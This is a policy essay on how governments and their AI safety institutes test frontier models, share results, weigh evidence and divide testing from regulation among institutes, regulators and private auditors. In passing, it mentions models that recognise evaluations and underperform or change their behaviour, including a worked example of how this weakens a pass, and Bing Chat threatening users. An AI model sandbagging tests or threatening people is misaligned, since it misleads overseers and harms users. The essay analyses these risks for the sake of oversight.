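### What the members agree on

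In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work
- choose between testing a model's best performance and its ordinary performance
- check the quality of the test and its results, for example by reading logs
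- report each evaluation separately
- state the main findings in language that non-specialists understand
- give the uncertainty and make the test realistic
- consider other languages and cultures

Most of this is ordinary good science, but the Korean officials in the earlier example could still use a report that followed these points to answer many of their questions.

The members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it tests could cause harm, what to prioritise when money and time are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI product and not just the model inside it.

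By the time they met again in Seoul in July, three members had published papers on three of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute wanted evaluators to publish as much as possible but hold back material such as weapons-related questions and jailbreaks. France's institute advised starting from the decision the test will inform and asking which results would change it. Singapore's institute described how to test complete systems in realistic conditions.

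The Network also finished its first guidance document, for organisations that run automated tests on other people's models. Its most useful advice for comparing countries' results is that evaluators should score all models in the same way, but may prompt each one differently to find out the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. The Network also advises evaluators to develop prompts on one set of questions and report results from a separate set, since the prompts may work well only on the questions used to develop them.

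The document leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents, models' tendencies and the help that models give people. It also leaves out how to interpret results. These subjects matter most for decisions about frontier models, so the Network has so far agreed on the easier part. It plans to work on agents next.

### Shared software

Institutes can resolve some of these differences without negotiating by using the same software. In 2024, UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and later added dozens of ready-made evaluations. If two institutes run the same Inspect test, the program sends the questions, handles errors and records the results in the same way. In the July 2025 cyber tests, AISI suggested code for translating each developer's format into standard Inspect terms, so that "message" and "tool use" meant the same thing for both models. The teams also used an American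 version of Cybench. Singapore has its own free platform, Moonshot, which it used for the language tests.

Shared software also makes a foreign result easier to check. If AISI gave another institute its code and logs, staff there could see whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, refused or ran out of tokens. They could repeat the test with a higher token limit. But they can't use Inspect to judge whether a Kiswahili translation makes sense, and it doesn't give them access to an unreleased model or a secret set of questions.

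### Britain's work with single partners

Two governments can share more with each other than a group of ten can. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Later that year the institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (unrelated to Singapore's Moonshot software). The company had launched it on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the joint findings on 23 July, which gave governments a few days' warning before the weights were due to become public.

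Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It took over the whole network in one of 10 attempts. In a separate test, it could not fully exploit any of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, while the best models managed about 20. But it did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month. Its safeguards did not stop it from attacking.

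The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is large enough to hold despite these limits. Kimi K3's single takeover of the network may matter more to a small business than that gap, because until that April no model had taken over the network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI later released the weights.

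Despite this cooperation, the White House asked developers two months later to withhold American models from AISI. Britain had by then begun to look for other partners. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the country would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes an agreement with Australia on 25 May to share information about frontier models, do joint research and possibly exchange staff. Australia's institute was still being set up, so at first it probably had more to learn than to offer.

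*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to found the institute. Three weeks later, Germany and Britain agreed to share testing methods, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. In their joint statement, reposted by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce as *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, points out that the EU AI Office has its own powers under the AI Act. Germany can therefore learn from British tests but can't decide for the EU what those tests show about a frontier model.

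### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also need to make sense of research that none of them carried out. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, reviews the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities and risks and identifies where experts disagree. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. AISI coordinated the interim version of May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025.

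The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, in time for that month's AI summit in India. BISI's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mentions its findings on AI's scientific abilities and on uneven use of the technology, which ranges from more than half the population in some countries to less than 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Officials in a small country can start from the report's shared account instead of hiring people to read hundreds of papers, and negotiators can discuss policy without first arguing about the facts.

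The report describes evidence and does not set rules or certify models. It also dates quickly. The 2026 edition appeared two months before AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview, so a minister who needed to know about the latest cyber risks that summer needed another source.

### Accepting another country's test

Formal recognition would go further than joint testing or shared methods, because a regulator would have to accept a foreign institute's test as meeting its own legal requirement, much as some countries accept each other's safety certificates for machinery. Neither the Network's guidance nor the announcements of Britain's agreements with Germany and Australia provide for such recognition.

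The EU comes closest to a formal link between the Network's work and regulation. Its Code of Practice makes developers consider information from the Network that the AI Office has endorsed, but they must still run their own evaluations. Article 39 of the AI Act also allows testing bodies outside the EU to check high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but it does not cover the evaluation of frontier models.

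A regulator would find it hard to justify recognizing a foreign institute's test results while the Network has no agreed method for testing agents or safeguards. It would also need to know that the institute had tested the same version of the model that people in the regulator's country use.

Regulators can use foreign results informally in the meantime. The EU AI Office could cite an AISI finding when asking a developer for documents, and South Korea's ministry could ask the developer why its risk assessment missed the problem.

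## How much evidence a rule needs, and whether testers should also regulate

A regulator with a test result, whether its own or another country's, still has to decide whether the result justifies restricting the model. Some dangerous models will reach the public if the law requires very strong evidence, and officials will hold back some harmless ones if it requires little. The choice also affects who should do the testing, because officials who both test a model and rule on it may interpret the result to suit the decision they want.

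### The case for waiting

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and called for rules based on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argued that governments should stick to existing regulation until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. For example, restricting a chatbot that repeats a poison recipe protects nobody if a search engine finds the same recipe in a minute.

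Legislators who act early may also write a law for the wrong danger and then find it hard to repeal. An essay in Lawfare argued that policymakers were acting too quickly. It cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had criticised some early campaigners for demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues took a more graded position in a 2024 article, reserving a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. On that view, a ministry could ask for a safety report on suspicion but would need much stronger evidence to ban a model.

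### Why the evidence may not come

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish, and a developer that avoids looking for a danger can truthfully say that it has no evidence of one. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft patched the problem without publishing a report that other developers could have learned from. Lawyers also commonly advise American companies not to write about dangers in their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

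Some disasters also follow a long run of good results. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. Transformer pointed out that, ideally, nobody will have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe, because none will happen. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) adds that people can sometimes predict a disaster that has never happened.

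Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. They found that the 2024 article did not disclose business affiliations for five of its 17 authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. The undisclosed affiliations are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because researchers had years of data on smokers' deaths by the mid-1960s and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

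Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. In February 2025 they judged that Britain had achieved one, by founding AISI, while the EU had fully achieved nine.

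A process rule can also act as a temporary ban. For example, if a rule requires a model to be tested and the developer has to wait three months for the result, the developer can't release the model during that time.

Even so, the two sides have moved closer together. A year after the veto, California passed SB 53, which mostly contains process rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a large group of writers, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies. It also notes that some once-hypothetical dangers are now documented, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws. Casper and Bommasani both contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies. It is harder to decide when a government should stop a release.

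### When a pass is good enough

Suppose developers want to release 100 similar models, and experts think that 10 of them have a dangerous ability. An institute's test catches eight of those 10 and wrongly flags nine of the 90 harmless models. Of the 83 models that pass, two are dangerous. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 2.4 percent.

Now suppose the models can recognise the test and underperform, so that the test catches only four of the dangerous ones. Then six of the 87 models that pass, or 6.9 percent, are dangerous.

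To decide whether to restrict a model, the regulator also has to compare the damage from the two possible mistakes. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much damage as needlessly restricting a harmless one, and that correct decisions do none. If the chance that the model is dangerous is p, the expected damage is 20p from releasing it and 1 − p from restricting it. Restriction is better when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 4.8 percent).

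| | Test catches 80 percent | Test catches 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless models that pass | 81 | 81 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 2.4 percent | 6.9 percent |
| Better decision | Release | Restrict |

The test report could look the same in both cases, since each model passed. The regulator also needs to know how often the test would catch a dangerous model. With these numbers, a pass justifies release only if the test catches at least about 60 percent of dangerous models. A regulator who thought the 80 and 40 percent figures equally likely would put the chance of danger at 4.7 percent, almost exactly at the threshold. Institutes could estimate the catch rate by trying their tests on models that researchers have trained to hide an ability, much as AISI did in its auditing game.

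Running the test again may not help, because a model that recognised the first test will probably recognise the second. If the two results were independent, a second pass on the weaker test would bring 6.9 percent down to 4.7.

People who seem to disagree about evidence may instead disagree about how much worse a wrong release is than a needless restriction. If it were only 10 times as bad, the threshold would be 9.1 percent and either pass would justify release. If it were 50 times as bad, the threshold would be 2 percent and neither would. The quality of the test affects the decision only if a wrong release is between about 13 and 40 times as bad.

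All these numbers are invented, and some critics doubt that anyone can supply real ones. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. Another essay in Lawfare proposes that governments decide without precise probabilities by following a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They would regulate if that reduced a meaningful risk of catastrophe.

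Maximin avoids false precision, but officials still have to judge which risks are "meaningful" and which worst cases to count. A restriction could also have a terrible worst case if, shortly before a cyberattack, it kept a hospital from getting a tool for finding software flaws. People who give rough probabilities at least have to state what they believe, so others can challenge it.

### Who should have to prove what

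In the example, an untested model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, which is above the threshold, so the regulator should hold it back until the developer produces a convincing pass. If experts had started from 3 percent, the regulator should release an untested model, and the government would need evidence of danger to stop it. With the better test, a fail would raise that 3 percent to about 20 percent. The burden of proof therefore depends partly on how likely experts thought danger was before any testing.

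Other industries have settled this in different ways. American drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, a rule that followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a sulfanilamide medicine in 1937. American carmakers certify their own cars, and the federal car safety agency tests some of them afterwards and can order a recall if it finds a defect. Recalls work for cars because owners can bring them back. They could also work for a closed model, but not for one whose weights are already public.

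Who can get the evidence most easily also matters. The developer has the model, the training records and the computers, and if the government has to prove danger, the developer benefits from not looking for it. But no developer can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. A fairer rule would make the developer show before release that competent people had tested the model properly. After release, the government would have to justify a lasting withdrawal, though it could impose a short one on weaker evidence while it investigated. The developer's burden before release should be heavier for open-weight models because the weights can't be recalled once they are published.

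### Four ways to organise testing and regulation

A government can use a tester that has no regulatory powers, have a separate regulator act on the tester's findings, give both jobs to one body, or license private auditors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a definition of accountability to AI governance in which outsiders can see what an organization does, make it explain its actions, and impose consequences. The same definition can be applied to testers.

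| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Speed | Secrecy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester without powers | Developers can refuse | Takes no fees from developers but needs their goodwill | Can start without legal steps | Can use classified knowledge | Nobody has to respond to its findings |
| Separate regulator | Regulator can compel | Tester has no decision to defend | Handover takes time | Two bodies have to share secrets | Regulator has to explain its decision |
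| One body | Can compel | May defend its own past decisions | No handover, but formal procedure | Fewer people see secrets | One body to question or sue |
| Licensed private auditors | Depends on contract or law | Developer usually pays | Can hire quickly | Suited to trade secrets, less so to classified ones | Depends on the licensing body |

### A tester without powers

Safety bodies can have influence without being regulators. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes ratings that buyers use. The institute can buy any car it wants to test, whereas AISI can't buy an unreleased model, so a developer that expects a bad rating can refuse access.

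The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a better precedent. It investigates plane crashes and recommends changes but cannot write aviation rules or fine an airline. But it can compel people to hand over evidence, and the transport department must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. Parliament could give AISI both advantages without letting it decide whether models are released.

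The NTSB also shows why separation can help. Its investigators sometimes conclude that the aviation regulator made a mistake, which would be awkward if they worked for it. But the comparison has limits, because crash investigators usually start with a wreck and can take a year to explain it. AI testers have to look for a danger that may not exist, often in a few weeks, while a company waits to launch.

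### A separate regulator

Dividing the work also separates questions of fact from questions of value. In the example above, an institute would estimate whether the chance of danger was 2.4 or 6.9 percent, and a regulator or parliament would decide how much worse a wrong release is than a needless restriction. The Commons business committee wants British ministers to define acceptable risk in much this way. If one body makes both judgements, it can quietly adjust either one to reach the answer it prefers.

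The regulator still has to understand what the testers tell it. Brundage and colleagues draw this lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They report that the American aviation regulator delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the plane's parts. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator felt undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. An AI regulator without its own technical staff could come to depend on developers in the same way.

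A regulator may also struggle to use classified evidence. If an institute used secret knowledge about weapons to find a flaw, the regulator might not be able to show the developer the evidence, and the developer could not then answer it properly.

The handover between the two bodies need not be slow if they agree in advance how to respond to test results. They could decide, for instance, that if a model takes over a well-defended network in a test, only vetted users will get access to it until its developer has improved the safeguards. People can agree on that response even if they disagree about whether a model will ever do this.

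### One body for both jobs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual model for a body that both tests and regulates. Rost rates the FDA's accountability for AI medical devices as "strong" because it reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order recalls. This is one author's rating. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Most did a single narrow job, such as reading scans, and none used generative AI.

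The FDA also relies heavily on trials that companies run themselves, so it does less testing than people sometimes assume. A medicine works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, whereas Rost notes that recent AI models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

A body that both tests and regulates has an advantage when a test gives an unexpected result. The EU AI Office can demand the developer's logs, run its own evaluation and order a change without persuading another agency. But if it has examined a model and raised no objection, its staff have a reason to play down evidence that they missed something. Developers may also be more guarded with testers who can fine them.

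Secrecy is more dangerous when the same officials test models and make decisions about them, because outsiders cannot tell whether the test or the decision was at fault. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the US government's secret rules for reviewing frontier models.

### Licensed private auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the checking while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent audits. The auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety claims. They would examine its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make safety decisions, as well as its models. A model test alone can't show whether staff could steal the weights or whether managers ignored a warning.

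Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and say the top two are not yet feasible. So for now, even a good audit offers limited protection against a company that tries to mislead its auditors.

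Their case for private auditors is that governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with new models. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the proposal. Their own figures also weaken the point about hiring. In January 2026 METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, far fewer than AISI. They estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide assessed the safety of frontier AI full time.

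The most serious problem is who pays the auditors. If developers choose and pay them, an audit firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives, including payment by insurers or from an industry levy, but think there is too little evidence to recommend one.

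American states have begun to write rules for auditors. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a California law signed in September gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess, but the fees must not depend on the result. This stops companies from paying extra for a favorable result, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of repeat business. The law does not require developers to be audited. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a court can consider that an audit took place but cannot treat it as conclusive, which should discourage companies from buying an easy audit to protect themselves in court.

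An earlier version of the California legislation would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI systems themselves, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Illinois has gone further than California on one point. A law signed there in July requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

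A year is a long time between AI audits. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's findings should expire automatically when the facts behind them change, and that a new release or serious incident should trigger another review. This approach would be more useful than setting a fixed date for the next audit, but it would need far more auditors than there are now.

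At the federal level, audits are voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed in September to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. A company could hire the firm that designed its safeguards and ask it to examine only the safest parts of the system. The accord does leave this gap, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

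### Dividing the work

Governments can combine these arrangements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure and that Britain's national accreditation service certify private firms that meet them. They admit that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate. In the United States, the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* covers both the government's testing centre and independent verification.

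Public testers are the better choice for work that needs classified knowledge. They should also test some unreleased models, so that a government does not rely entirely on people whom developers pay. Private auditors could check company security and whether managers follow their own safety policies. This work takes many hours but rarely requires classified knowledge.

The decision to restrict a model is best left to a regulator that publishes its reasons and whose orders a developer can challenge in court. The testers should have a legal right to the evidence they need, and the regulator should have to reply to their warnings by a deadline. This would keep much of what is useful about AISI's separation from regulation, but developers and ministers would not be free to ignore the institute. Decisions would take somewhat longer, so the regulator would also need the power to pause a release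 for a few weeks while the testers finished their work.
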